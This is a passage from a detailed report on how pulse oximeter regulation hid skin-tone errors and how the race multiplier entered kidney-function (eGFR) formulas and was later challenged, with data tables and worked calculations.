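The FDA recommended that labels break accuracy down by level of saturation, in steps of ten points, but not by skin color, a breakdown Hewlett-Packard had published for its ear oximeter in 1976. A separate figure for dark-skinned volunteers would have been nearly worthless, however, because it would have rested on forty readings from two people, and twenty readings from one finger largely repeat that finger's peculiarities. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* quotes the FDA acknowledging that it did not recommend studies "statistically powered to detect differences" between groups. The guidance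 ensured that a few dark-skinned people took part, but their results could hardly affect whether a device was cleared.

### What manufacturers disclosed

After clearing a device, the FDA publishes a short summary of the submission. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 of these summaries, from 1996 to 2024, for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* reports the results, which appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*.

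| Period | Summaries | With at least one term |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

Ferryman concludes that the findings show "the limits of voluntary guidance alone". The guidance evidently had some effect, but three-quarters of the later summaries still contained none of the terms. These numbers don't establish the headline that few manufacturers test for skin-tone bias, because a summary can leave out a test that the company did.

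The FDA had reviewed the full submissions, with quite different results. Among 44 that included clinical data, skin categories appeared in 11 of the 22 from before the guidance and 21 of the 22 from after. Some of the summaries that used none of the terms were also for devices that needed no clinical study. If such devices accounted for 44% of the later summaries, as in the FDA's sample, then the 67 that used one of the terms would be about 45% of the summaries for devices with a clinical study. This is a rough calculation, since the two reviews cover different years and documents.

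So most manufacturers that ran studies after 2013 probably recorded skin color in some form, but the records were poor. Most used two or three categories, such as light, medium and dark, often without defining them. Only one of the 22 later submissions used a recognized color scale. The studies had a median of 12 subjects, which under the guidance meant two with dark skin.

Hospitals had even less information than the FDA, and so little basis for avoiding the worst devices. A hospital comparing two oximeters could read the public summaries and the labels, but both usually omitted skin color. Before the guidance, only 2 of 22 labels mentioned darker skin. Among the later submissions, 6 of 22 did, while 17 of 22 warned that nail polish or artificial nails could affect accuracy.

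### Why complaints did not raise the alarm

The FDA also gets information outside the clearance process, because manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. From January 2000 to October 2023 it received 12,248 such reports about prescription oximeters. Its staff searched them for the word "skin", added every report of a death, and read the resulting 681 reports.

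Of 101 reports that possibly concerned inaccurate readings, three mentioned an African American patient, and in all three the patient had died. Another three mentioned skin color, describing it as "dark skin", "light brown skin" and "light skin". 85 of the 101 reports contained too little information to tell why the reading might have been wrong.

The 101 is a minimum, because this search would have missed a report that an oximeter had read too high on a patient who survived, unless the report contained the word "skin". For the 2022 meeting, FDA staff also searched for words such as "inaccurate" and "incorrect", but again the reports lacked the detail needed to explain the errors. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in testimony that essentially none of the 12,000 reports gave the patient's race.

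Better forms might have helped a little, but the main difficulty is that people report what they notice, and nobody at the bedside can see this error. Among the death reports, 40% mentioned alarms that stayed silent or were too quiet, and 16 described oximeters that kept showing readings after the patient had died. In 2015 the manufacturer Covidien recalled devices because parts of the displayed numbers could be missing, a fault that affected 317,257 units.

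Even a doctor who draws arterial blood and finds the discrepancy has no obvious malfunction to report. Weininger told the FDA's advisers that when the true value is 92%, a properly working oximeter can be expected to read below 86% or above 98% in five of every 100 patients. A five-point error in one patient is therefore within what the manufacturer promised. It becomes evidence of a fault only when someone compares many patients and finds that the errors are larger, or more often upward, in those with dark skin. Nobody can make that comparison from complaints, because they rarely record skin color and people don't report accurate readings. The FDA says it cannot use these reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

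The lack of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that oximeters worked equally well on all patients.

### Measuring oxygen and diagnosing a lack of it

The FDA had cleared oximeters only to measure oxygen saturation, not to diagnose low blood oxygen. To claim that its device could make this diagnosis, a company would have had to submit clinical evidence that it was safe and effective for that purpose. Companies had little reason to do so, since doctors already used oximeters this way.

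The distinction affected what manufacturers had to prove. A study of diagnosis would presumably have counted how many patients with low oxygen the device missed, which is the harm at issue for people with dark skin. A study of measurement needed to report only the average size of the errors in healthy volunteers. The FDA concedes that extrapolating from these volunteers to critically ill patients "remains a challenge".

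Oximeters sold for sport, aviation or general wellness generally escaped FDA review because they officially had no medical purpose, but many buyers used them medically. In a test of 11 popular fingertip models by the 2013 method, five exceeded the 3-point limit, and nine performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

### The defense that devices met the standard

When the FDA's advisers met in 2022, the agency could say that it had long required data on people with different skin pigmentation. Weininger defended the laboratory test as a way to compare devices under stable conditions, and acknowledged that they are likely to perform worse in real use. This is a fair defense of the test for its original purpose, because if every hospital study used different patients and timing, nobody could tell whether one oximeter was better than another. But a standardized comparison doesn't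 require that nearly all the volunteers have light skin.

Manufacturers made a similar case. Medtronic, which sells Nellcor oximeters, had pooled data from its earlier validation trials, covering 88 people and about 18,000 samples. Its representative reported that readings were within 2% of the directly measured values overall, consistent with FDA requirements, and that accuracy was slightly better on lighter skin. The company did not consider the difference clinically significant, though it saw room for improvement. According to doctors at the Baylor College of Medicine, manufacturers also responded to the hospital studies by saying that the problem lay with other companies' devices.

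Steven Barker of Masimo criticized the hospital studies. Most didn't identify the oximeter model, and the blood samples and oximeter readings were often more than ten minutes apart. The FDA agrees that such delays can exaggerate the disagreement between the two. This objection casts some doubt on the exact size of the error in hospital records. It explains the racial difference less convincingly, because a delay affects everybody's readings, and the San Francisco laboratory had found the same kind of error with simultaneous measurements.

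The claim that devices met the standard is probably true for most cleared models, but the standard allowed large errors in a small group. The companies and the FDA also had more information than was needed to check whether a device passed. Medtronic's representative said the company went back to its own data "when questions emerged", so it already had trial data it could have compared by skin color. The FDA had asked for every volunteer's individual readings since 2013, and 21 of the 22 later submissions in its sample included them. A study with two dark-skinned volunteers reveals little, but dozens of studies together might have revealed the pattern, even with crude skin categories and different devices.

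## How a race multiplier entered kidney tests, 1999–2009

When the FDA cleared oximeters, a pooled figure hid differences by skin color. Kidney researchers, by contrast, looked for a difference by race, found one and included it in their formula. The formula came from a trial about diet, and within fourteen years almost every American laboratory routinely calculated it or a successor with the same kind of race term.

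### A formula from a diet trial

The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study tested whether eating less protein or controlling blood pressure more strictly slows kidney disease. The trial was unusual in that staff actually measured the GFR of 1,628 patients with chronic kidney disease, using a tracer called iothalamate.

Cockcroft and Gault's 1976 formula, the usual one at the time, came from 249 men in Canadian hospitals and had no race term. It overestimated GFR in the MDRD patients by 16%. In *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), Andrew Levey and colleagues used the trial's data to build a better formula. They fitted it to 1,070 randomly chosen patients and tested it on the other 558.

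*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists the 16 variables that the formula's developers considered, including weight, diabetes, blood pressure and blood calcium. They used stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables one at a time depending on whether they improve the prediction. Six variables remained, all highly significant (P < 0.001): creatinine, age, sex, ethnicity (Black or not), and blood tests for urea and albumin. In the 558 test patients, the formula explained 90.3% of the variation in the logarithm of GFR. Cockcroft and Gault's formula explained 84.2%, even after a correction for its average error.

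A version from 2000 dropped the urea and albumin tests, as *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts, and the researchers later adjusted the constants to suit a standardized creatinine test. The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* gives the result:

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

Creatinine is in milligrams per deciliter and age in years. The race term is a multiplier because the regression uses logarithms. The fitted logarithm of GFR was 0.19 higher for Black patients than for other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. A constant difference between logarithms is a constant ratio between the original numbers, here 1.212. A result of 50 therefore became 61 for a patient recorded as Black. The multiplier is equivalent to assuming that Black patients had about 18% more creatinine in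 their blood than other patients with the same GFR, since 1.212^(1/1.154) is about 1.18.

This number was estimated from few Black patients. Franks, in *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations?*, counts 197 Black patients among the 1,628, so the random sample used to fit the formula probably included about 130 of them.

### The muscle-mass explanation

Levey and colleagues had reason to consider race because a national health survey of 18,723 people had already found higher creatinine in Black Americans than in White Americans. More kidney disease among Black Americans could have explained that result. But in the MDRD study, Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients with the same measured GFR, so something other than filtration had to be raising it.

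The researchers suggested muscle mass as the explanation, writing that according to earlier studies, "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", and citing three of them. Franks found that the three studies included only 176 Black children and adults in total. One, from 1977, compared the chemical elements in the bodies of Black and White adults. Another, from 1978, measured body density and proportions in children. The third, from 1990, was about creatine kinase, a muscle enzyme, and its title describes the racial variation in that enzyme as "unrelated to lean body mass". *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the evidence suffered from convenience sampling and a lack of validated ways to assess muscle.

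The claim that Black Americans have more muscle on average was poorly cited, but better data support it. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the multiplier, cites a nationally representative survey in which average muscle mass was 11% greater in Black than in White Americans. It also cites studies in which the difference persisted after adjustment for age, sex, height and weight. If creatinine rises in proportion to muscle, 11% more muscle would explain a good part of an 18% difference in creatinine.

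Muscle is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. Franks notes that in later studies the association between race and GFR persisted after researchers adjusted for body size and composition. Among American patients with chronic kidney disease, a creatinine gap of about 9% remained. The rest is unknown, though diet could contribute, and so could drugs that stop the kidneys from secreting creatinine. The formulas accounted for neither. The same research group later built a formula on cystatin C alone that needed no race term, which suggests that the difference has to do with creatinine and not with how well the kidneys filter.

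The cause matters to anyone using the formula. If the multiplier stands for muscle, it is a crude substitute, because it raises a frail Black patient's result by 21% and leaves a White bodybuilder's unchanged. If it stands for what American trial patients ate or which drugs they took around 1990, there is little reason to expect the same figure elsewhere or decades later. Researchers later found that it fitted badly in several African and European groups.

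### Why the term looked like progress

Leaving race out would also have caused errors. Suppose Levey and colleagues had fitted a single equation to all their patients, 12% of them Black, and that the Black patients were otherwise like the rest. The equation would have overestimated GFR by about 2% for the others and underestimated it by about 16% for Black patients. A Black patient with a measured GFR of 65 would have received an estimate of about 55 on average, and might have received a false diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and too small a dose of some drugs.

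Specialists regarded the race adjustment as an advance, according to Delgado, Baweja and colleagues in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, the interim report of a task force that reviewed the formulas in 2020 and 2021. Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of White Americans, and specialists now had a formula based partly on measurements of Black people's kidneys. It was also more accurate than Cockcroft and Gault's formula when researchers tested it on participants in the African American Study of Kidney Disease and Hypertension (AASK). In 2007, *Evaluation of the modification of diet in renal disease study equation* reported only small differences in the formula's performance by race when the estimate was below 60. The formula's developers still defended the race term in *Kidney Disease, Race, and GFR Estimation* (2020) as a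 stand-in for muscle mass, like age and sex.

This seems a reasonable statistical case for the race term, which removed an average error in the group where that error was largest. But a better fit to the MDRD patients could not show whether a doctor should apply that average to an individual based on the race recorded in a chart.

### The 2009 formula

The MDRD formula had a different fault that bothered specialists more. Its developers had fitted it to people with kidney disease, and it read too low in people with healthier kidneys. A research group with federal funding, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), set out to fix this. The group pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, all with measured GFR, and published a new formula in 2009:

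eGFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms make the curve bend at κ. When creatinine is above κ, the min term equals 1 and the estimate falls steeply as creatinine rises. When creatinine is below κ, the max term equals 1 and the estimate falls more gradually.

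The group then compared the two formulas in 3,896 people from sixteen other studies. The last two rows show the results of that comparison.

| | MDRD | CKD-EPI 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original data | 1,628 | 8,254 |
| Of whom Black | 197 (12%) | 2,585 (31%) |
| Race multiplier | 1.212 | 1.159 |
| Extra creatinine this assumes at the same GFR | 18% | 13% |
| Median shortfall from measured GFR | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
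| Estimates within 30% of measured GFR | 80.6% | 84.1% |

The new formula was more accurate overall, and when applied to the whole country, it implied that about 3 million fewer people had chronic kidney disease. Its race multiplier was smaller than the MDRD formula's, but the CKD-EPI group still included race in every model it tried, so it never tested how well a formula without race could do.

Two different data sets had now produced a similar multiplier, which is decent evidence that the difference in creatinine was real in American kidney patients. The second result was not fully independent, though, because the pooled data included the MDRD patients. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, AASK supplied 1,807 participants, all of them Black, or about 70% of the Black people in the pool. They had high blood pressure and reduced kidney function but no diabetes, and nearly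 half had a yearly income below $15,000. The group's regression had no term for the study each person came from, so anything peculiar to AASK could have ended up in the race multiplier.

The comparison on other people could have settled this, but only 384 of the 3,896 people in it were Black. The group reported that the results were consistent across races but did not publish the figures.

### One patient, two results

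Take a man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per deciliter, four times the value of κ for men. The 2009 formula gives

141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.680 ≈ 17.9

if his chart records him as anything but Black. If it records him as Black, the result is 17.9 × 1.159, or about 20.8. With the MDRD formula, the two figures are 17.7 and 21.4.

A limit of 20 lies between them. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can begin to gain waiting time, which helps decide who gets a donated kidney, only when his GFR is 20 or lower. The American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change* notes that most transplant centers require an eGFR of 20 or less before they approve a patient. This man would have reached the limit when his creatinine was about 3.3 if he were recorded as non-Black, but if he is recorded as Black, he has to wait until it is about 3.7. If his eGFR, calculated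 with the multiplier, falls by 3 points a year, the delay is about a year.

Whether the delay is unfair to him depends on his true GFR, which nobody has measured. If he resembles the average Black participant in the 2009 data, his true GFR is about 21, and a White man with a true GFR of 21 wouldn't qualify either. If he produces no more creatinine than the average White man, the formula gives the same answer, but his true GFR is about 18 and he loses a year on the list because of the multiplier.

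The estimate is also rough for everyone. Among people with an eGFR below 60, about 80% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value. For an estimate of 20.8, that margin means a true GFR between 16 and 30, a range much wider than the 3-point gap between the man's two results. These errors favor some patients and harm others, but the multiplier shifts every Black patient's result in the same direction.

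A cystatin C test would have helped in borderline cases like his, and international guidelines recommended it for confirmation. But the College of American Pathologists' *Kidney Biomarkers* (2020), which reports on a survey of laboratories, found that only 7% performed the test themselves, while the rest sent samples away.

### How the calculation became automatic

Levey and colleagues considered laboratory use from the start. Sadovsky reported in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, that they had concluded laboratories could run the formula if they knew the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

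The National Kidney Foundation's guidelines then recommended the formula, as did the National Kidney Disease Education Program (NKDEP), an initiative of the National Institutes of Health. A 2007 position paper by the Midwest CKD Coalition cited both, along with national guidance on high blood pressure, in urging laboratories to report eGFR.

Laboratories had good reasons to print eGFR. Kidney disease causes no symptoms until the damage is substantial, and creatinine is hard to interpret on its own. The College of American Pathologists' *Current Status Of Reporting Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) for Adults* (2011) explains that in many groups of people, a creatinine level at the top of the normal range already means that about half of kidney function is lost. A doctor who saw only the creatinine result could easily miss the loss. In a large Canadian study, first referrals to kidney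 specialists rose by 68% after laboratories began to print eGFR.

In the College's surveys, the share of laboratories reporting eGFR rose from 3% in 2003 to 20% in 2005, 50% in 2007 and 84% in 2011. These shares may be somewhat too high for the country as a whole, because the College surveyed only participants in its own quality-testing program. NKDEP ran a separate survey in 2006 and 2007, sampling from more than 20,000 laboratories so that its figure would cover small ones, such as those in doctors' offices. A timeline from the American College of Physicians (2020) shows the share reaching 90% in 2013. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’*, Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, says it took eight years from the 1999 publication for half of American laboratories to report eGFR, and fourteen for almost all to do so.

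By 2011, 82% of the laboratories that reported eGFR did so with every creatinine result. NKDEP had suggested this for laboratories whose computer systems couldn't identify patients for whom the estimate was unsuitable, such as amputees or people with very large muscles, leaving doctors to make that judgment. A doctor who ordered a routine blood test in 1998 got a creatinine level and could consider the patient's build. Ten or fifteen years later, the same order usually produced an eGFR from a formula that included race, even if the doctor had never heard of the MDRD study.

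Laboratories were slow to change formulas, even where nobody defended the old version. In 2011, 39% still used the original MDRD constants with newly standardized creatinine tests, which made every eGFR about 5% too high. Only 4% had adopted the 2009 CKD-EPI formula. In the 2019 survey, 31% used it and 23% used outdated equations. Some of the later delay in removing the race term probably had little to do with race, because many laboratories didn't revisit a calculation already in use.

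### Who decided a patient's race

Delgado and colleagues describe race in the MDRD study as self-identified, but two more detailed accounts contradict this. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that study staff assigned it by skin color. The American Society of Nephrology writes that staff recorded it at a first visit, from a list that included White, Black, "Other" and "Unknown" but had no entry for people of mixed race. For the analysis, the researchers counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as White. The studies pooled in 2009 had no common way of determining race, and some of those used to check the formula were European, where Black patients may differ in ancestry and living conditions from those in the United States.

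So the multiplier described a difference between people whose race trial staff had judged largely by appearance. Hospitals then applied it to patients classified differently, by their own answer on a form or by a clerk's or doctor's impression. Franks points out that not all doctors discuss race with their patients and some guess from appearance.

Laboratories often received blood samples without being told the patient's race. NKDEP's *Reporting eGFR*, last reviewed in July 2008, therefore recommended printing two results, one for African Americans and one for everyone else, and letting the doctor choose. A laboratory that knew the patient's race could print just one. If the software could not handle race, NKDEP suggested printing the lower result with a comment such as "For African Americans, multiply by 1.212", so a doctor who overlooked the comment would have used the number without the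 race term. By 2021, according to Delgado and colleagues, almost all American laboratories printed both results.

NKDEP gave mixed ancestry as another reason for printing both results, because it can make a patient hard to classify. But the formula had no value in between. Seaborg writes in *Making the Switch to Race-Free GFR Estimates* that the calculation required an entry of "African-American or non-African-American", and Franks asks which of the two a doctor should have chosen for Barack Obama, who had a Black father and a White mother. NKDEP also advised rounding results below 60 to whole numbers, so the report for the man with a creatinine of 3.6 would have shown both 18 and 21. If he had one Black parent, his doctor's choice between them would have decided whether he could start gaining waiting time.

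## Evidence and protest against the race multiplier, 2003–2019

American laboratories printed two eGFR results, one with the race multiplier and one without, because they often did not know a patient's race. From 2008 on, researchers measured GFR in Black patients in Africa, Europe and Brazil, and nearly always found the lower result, without the multiplier, more accurate. American guidelines kept the multiplier. The first American hospital to change its reports did so in 2017, after a first-year medical student had asked about the formula in class.

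### Tests outside the United States

In 2008 van Deventer and colleagues tested the MDRD formula against measured GFR in 100 Black South Africans who had kidney disease or were at risk of it. With the multiplier of 1.212, the formula overestimated GFR by a median of 13.1 points. Without it, the error was 1.9 points, small enough to be due to chance.

Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*, found twelve studies that tested the formulas with and without the race multiplier, nine of them outside the United States. The table shows six of those nine, plus a study from Kinshasa. The first row is for the MDRD formula, the last covers both formulas, and the others are for the 2009 CKD-EPI formula. Errors are averages or medians in points, and a plus sign means the estimate was too high.

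| Place and year | Black participants | Error with multiplier | Error without | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2008 | 100 with or at risk of kidney disease | +13.1 | +1.9 | 52% → 74% |
| France, 2012 | 64 with sickle cell disease | +30.2 | +10.7 | not reported |
| South Africa, 2016 | 97 with untreated HIV | +26.7 | +10.2 | 41% → 63% |
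| Kinshasa, 2018 | 93 healthy adults | +17.2 | +2.3 | 73% → 82% |
| DR Congo and Ivory Coast, 2019 | 494, healthy and ill | +13.3 | 0.0 | 65% → 78% |
| Brazil, 2020 | 61 with kidney disease | +3.2 | −0.5 | 67% → 75% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | 266 hospital patients | about +20 | +2 to +7 | about 56% → 76% |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. People who are ill often lose muscle and make less creatinine, so a creatinine formula overestimates their kidney function whatever their race. Removing any upward adjustment brings the estimate closer to the truth by coincidence, as Umeukeje and colleagues concede. This probably explains part of the improvement in the patients with HIV and sickle cell disease, for whom the formula still read about 10 points too high without the multiplier. Arlet and colleagues (2012) also note in the French sickle cell study, *Determination of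 the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, that many patients with sickle cell disease have unusually high GFR.

The Kinshasa study avoids this problem. In *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* (2018), Bukabau, Sumaili and colleagues chose people at random from the general population and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity or signs of kidney disease. The participants' GFR, measured with iohexol, averaged 92. The 2009 formula gave an average of 109 with the multiplier and 94 without it. With the multiplier, 20% of the estimates were within 10% of the measured value, compared with 52% without it.

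Removing the multiplier did not help everywhere. In the larger group from Congo and Ivory Coast, the MDRD formula's estimates were 8.2 points too high with the multiplier and 7.8 too low without it, an error of almost the same size. Wyatt and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya*, found only a small gain from removing the multiplier from the 2009 formula. The formula's estimates averaged 10% too high with the multiplier and 4% too low without it, and the share within 30% of measured GFR rose from 82% to 85%.

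Studies outside the United States also questioned the American multiplier. In *Performance of GFR Estimating Equations in African Europeans*, Flamant, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues (2013) argued for a lower race factor than the one used for African Americans. Gama and colleagues (2021) warned in a later British study, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, that the American adjustment could reduce Black patients' access to care. In Brazil, Rocha and colleagues (2020) concluded in *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* that the 2009 formula worked acceptably there and had a smaller bias without the adjustment. The errors in the Brazilian study were small in points partly because all the patients had kidney disease, and a percentage multiplier adds fewer points to a low estimate.

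Body size may explain why the multiplier fitted Black Americans better than Africans. *Comparison of equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate in screening* (Omuse and colleagues, 2017) notes that van Deventer's South African patients weighed 69.5 kilograms on average and the MDRD patients 79.6. Within the MDRD study, the Black patients were heavier than the White ones. The healthy adults in Kinshasa averaged 63 kilograms. If the multiplier reflected the build of Black Americans in a few trials, it would overestimate kidney function in lighter people elsewhere. Omuse and colleagues still considered it unsettled whether Africans needed a race correction.

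### Why American guidelines kept the multiplier

The American researchers knew that their formula worked poorly in some other countries. After 2009 the CKD-EPI group tried a version with four racial categories and tested it in the United States and abroad. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the errors approached 30 to 35 points in the Japanese and South African groups. The researchers concluded that the original two-category formula was still suitable for everyone in the United States and Europe.

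They therefore treated the African results as a limit on where the formula could be used. Guidelines encouraged this reading. Holness and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of equations to estimate glomerular filtration rate in South Africans*, explain that international and South African guidelines recommended the CKD-EPI formula unless another had proved more accurate, so researchers had to check it in their own populations. On that view, a study from Kinshasa was a reason to change practice only in Kinshasa. American guideline writers also had American data in which the multiplier removed an average error, which is probably the main reason they did not act.

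This was a defensible judgment about accuracy in American patients. But the foreign studies should have cast more doubt on the explanation that Black people in general had more muscle. If that were true, the multiplier should have worked in Johannesburg and Kinshasa too. Its failure there suggested that it reflected something about particular American patients, perhaps their weight or diet, which researchers might be able to identify and measure directly. The European results were also hard to reconcile with the CKD-EPI group's advice, which had covered Europe.

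### A student's question in Boston

In 2015 or 2016 (accounts differ), Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, was teaching first-year Harvard medical students about eGFR. One of them, Cameron Nutt, asked why the formula made kidney function look better in Black people, who have the highest risk of kidney failure. Two other students, Danika Barry and Leo Eisenstein, shared his doubts, according to *Confronting race in diagnosis*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

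The question doesn't refute the multiplier, because a group can have more kidney failure and also have more creatinine at the same GFR, which is the difference the multiplier corrects for. But Nutt had pointed to the danger of a mistake, since an estimate that is too high does more harm to people whose kidneys are more likely to fail.

Hoenig gave the usual answer about muscle mass, then reviewed the studies with her students, some of whom belonged to the Racial Justice Coalition. They found no compelling reason to keep the multiplier. Titus (2021), in a magazine for pathologists, describes the meetings that followed. Hoenig and the students first met the head of the hospital's laboratory, who "loved eGFR" because it saved doctors the arithmetic, but was moved by their case. They also met the chief of medicine, the laboratory committee, the kidney specialists, the staff responsible for quality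 in primary care, and the pharmacists. The pharmacists still used Cockcroft and Gault's race-free formula, so the change would have had little effect on their calculations.

Hoenig recalls "a million meetings" but little resistance. Many colleagues were surprised to learn that eGFR was only an estimate, and after that they gave up the race multiplier easily. The transplant team started using the lower number for every patient on January 1, 2017, without waiting for new software. Using the lower number let Black patients qualify for the waiting list sooner. The hospital's laboratory reports changed in March.

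The hospital dropped the racial labels, although accounts of this episode usually say that it dropped the multiplier. The new report gave every patient both numbers, as a range, with a short text about kidney function and its decline with age. For the man with a creatinine of 3.6 in the earlier example, the 2009 formula would give a range of 18 to 21, whatever his race. The text mattered because a lower number on its own could suddenly make many people appear to have kidney disease. The hospital had built its own record system, which had room for the text, but other hospitals' software might not have allowed it.

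Hoenig told Titus she was not sure that showing both numbers was right. Doing so spared doctors from classifying patients by race, but a range of 18 to 21 suggests more precision than the formula has.

Few hospitals followed in the next two years. Students at Vanderbilt University asked the Harvard students for advice, then spent nearly two years persuading their own departments. A working group at the University of Washington took more than two years. Neither institution changed its reports until 2020.

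### San Francisco and the article in JAMA

A laboratory could remove the race modifier from its reports, or restore it, without a national decision. San Francisco General Hospital's laboratory removed it in October 2019. MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction in U.S.* reports that the hospital later planned to restore race-based results, and that four of its clinicians started a petition against the plan.

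In November 2019, the same four had called in the *San Francisco Examiner* for an end to the modifier. They wrote that accepting it "reinforces antiquated colonial myths" of a fundamental difference between races. According to AAMC's summary, critics at the University of California, San Francisco, also argued that muscle mass varies widely among people of the same race, that two categories cannot describe a diverse group of patients, and that an overestimate can delay a Black patient's care.

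Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, wanted to replace the creatinine formula rather than just remove its race multiplier. MDedge reports that she called for a rapid move to cystatin C in an editorial. The Kinshasa study supports her on accuracy, since 91% of estimates from a cystatin C formula without race fell within 30% of measured GFR, compared with 73% for the creatinine formula with its multiplier. But cystatin C tests were harder to get, because most American laboratories had to send the samples elsewhere.

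The objection reached a much wider medical audience in 2019, when Nwamaka Eneanya of the University of Pennsylvania and two colleagues published *Reconsidering the Consequences of Using Race to Estimate Kidney Function* in *JAMA*. They wrote that the multiplier could affect drug doses, referral to a specialist, entry into clinical trials and access to the transplant list. They also objected to the race categories, in part because the formulas had no place for people who declined to state their race, according to a summary by Ladenheim, Tran and colleagues of the University of California, Davis.

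Peter Reese, one of the coauthors, objected on Twitter that the article was mainly about imprecision and a lack of transparency, not about whether the formulas led insidiously to discrimination (Reese, 2019). The article listed plausible benefits of using race as well as harms, and asked whether other common variables could replace race with equal precision. Reese wondered why the field had taken more than a decade to ask that question.

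The complaint about transparency was well founded. Hoenig told Titus that in some hospitals the software took race from the patient's registration and displayed the matching eGFR without telling the doctor, so some doctors who believed they ignored race were using it. In others, the report just told doctors to multiply the result themselves if the patient was Black, and many probably didn't bother. Two Black patients with identical blood tests could therefore get different treatment because their hospitals used different software.

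### The developers' defense

Andrew Levey, Lesley Inker and colleagues answered the critics in *Kidney Disease, Race, and GFR Estimation* (May 2020). They defended race as a stand-in for muscle mass and argued that without it, the formula would systematically underestimate GFR in Black patients.

This empirical claim was probably right for Black Americans on average. Levey and three colleagues found in 2020 that leaving race out changed the median error for Black participants from zero to 4 points too low. However, they used the data from which their group had built the formula, so the test was not independent, and a formula usually fits its own data well. Umeukeje and colleagues countered with ten other studies, two of them American, in which removing race reduced the 2009 formula's bias.

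Those two American studies do little to refute Levey. One, by Atta and colleagues, tested people with and without HIV. Among those without it, the formula's estimates were 5.1 points too high with the multiplier and 8.2 too low without it, so removing it made the error larger. The right multiplier for them would have been between 1 and 1.159. The other, by Zelnick and colleagues, looked at patients with a measured GFR below 45 and found estimates 3.1 points too high with the multiplier and 1.7 too low without it. But people selected for a low measurement tend to be those whose measurement fell below their estimate, so the estimates look too high in any group. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* found this pattern in other patients of the same cohort. It also found that when people were grouped by estimated GFR, which is what a doctor knows, the formula with its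 race term was less than a point off for Black participants.

Levey and colleagues also warned of unintended consequences. Removing the multiplier lowers a Black patient's estimate by about 14%, so some people with adequate kidney function would be diagnosed with kidney disease. In the AAMC article, Inker gave the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug. If doctors stop it at an eGFR of 30, a patient whose estimate falls from 34 to 29 would lose it and might have to take insulin, which costs more and can have side effects. Low estimates can also lead to smaller drug doses or keep patients out of clinical trials.

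The critics' example was the transplant list, where the same 14% difference helps the patient. Both sides were right about the direction of these effects, but before 2020 neither could say how many patients they would help or harm. Hospitals could also use different numbers for different decisions. Beth Israel's transplant team used the lower result while its pharmacists used a different formula, and the University of Washington's transplant team already used the lower number for every patient before the laboratory changed its reports. Local practices like these could reduce the harm from keeping the multiplier, and perhaps from removing it.

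The developers answered the objection that muscle varies within every race by saying that the reasons for the difference were "only partly understood". This answer is partly fair, since a correction can improve estimates on average even if nobody knows why it works. But without knowing why, nobody can predict where it will fail, and the results from Kinshasa showed that it could fail badly.

The developers partly accepted the objection about categories. They proposed that doctors tell patients about the use of race, accommodate those who would not state theirs, and make decisions together with the patient. Mallika Mendu, a kidney specialist in Boston, had already tried telling her patients. She told Brigham and Women's Hospital's magazine that she found the adjustment confusing and hard to explain when she said it out loud, so she stopped using it. Some doctors did not know that race was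 factored into the result, so they could not tell their patients.

The disagreement about cystatin C was mostly over timing. Levey and colleagues wanted it as a confirmatory test, along with direct measurement, and said they would prefer to avoid using race once a better, evidence-based substitute existed. Grubbs thought cystatin C was good enough to switch to immediately. Better data and wider testing could settle that dispute.

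Data could not settle whether a laboratory may apply a group average to someone because of the race in their chart. The critics in the *Examiner* thought the practice taught doctors a false idea of race, which would be a reason to stop it even if the estimates became somewhat less accurate. Levey and colleagues put accuracy first and regarded race as an undesirable but useful variable. Mendu based her position on which mistake she thought was worse. She accepted that the original studies "saw a real difference", but told MDedge, "I'd rather over diagnose than not diagnose in a timely way."

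## What brought both flaws to public attention, 2020–2021

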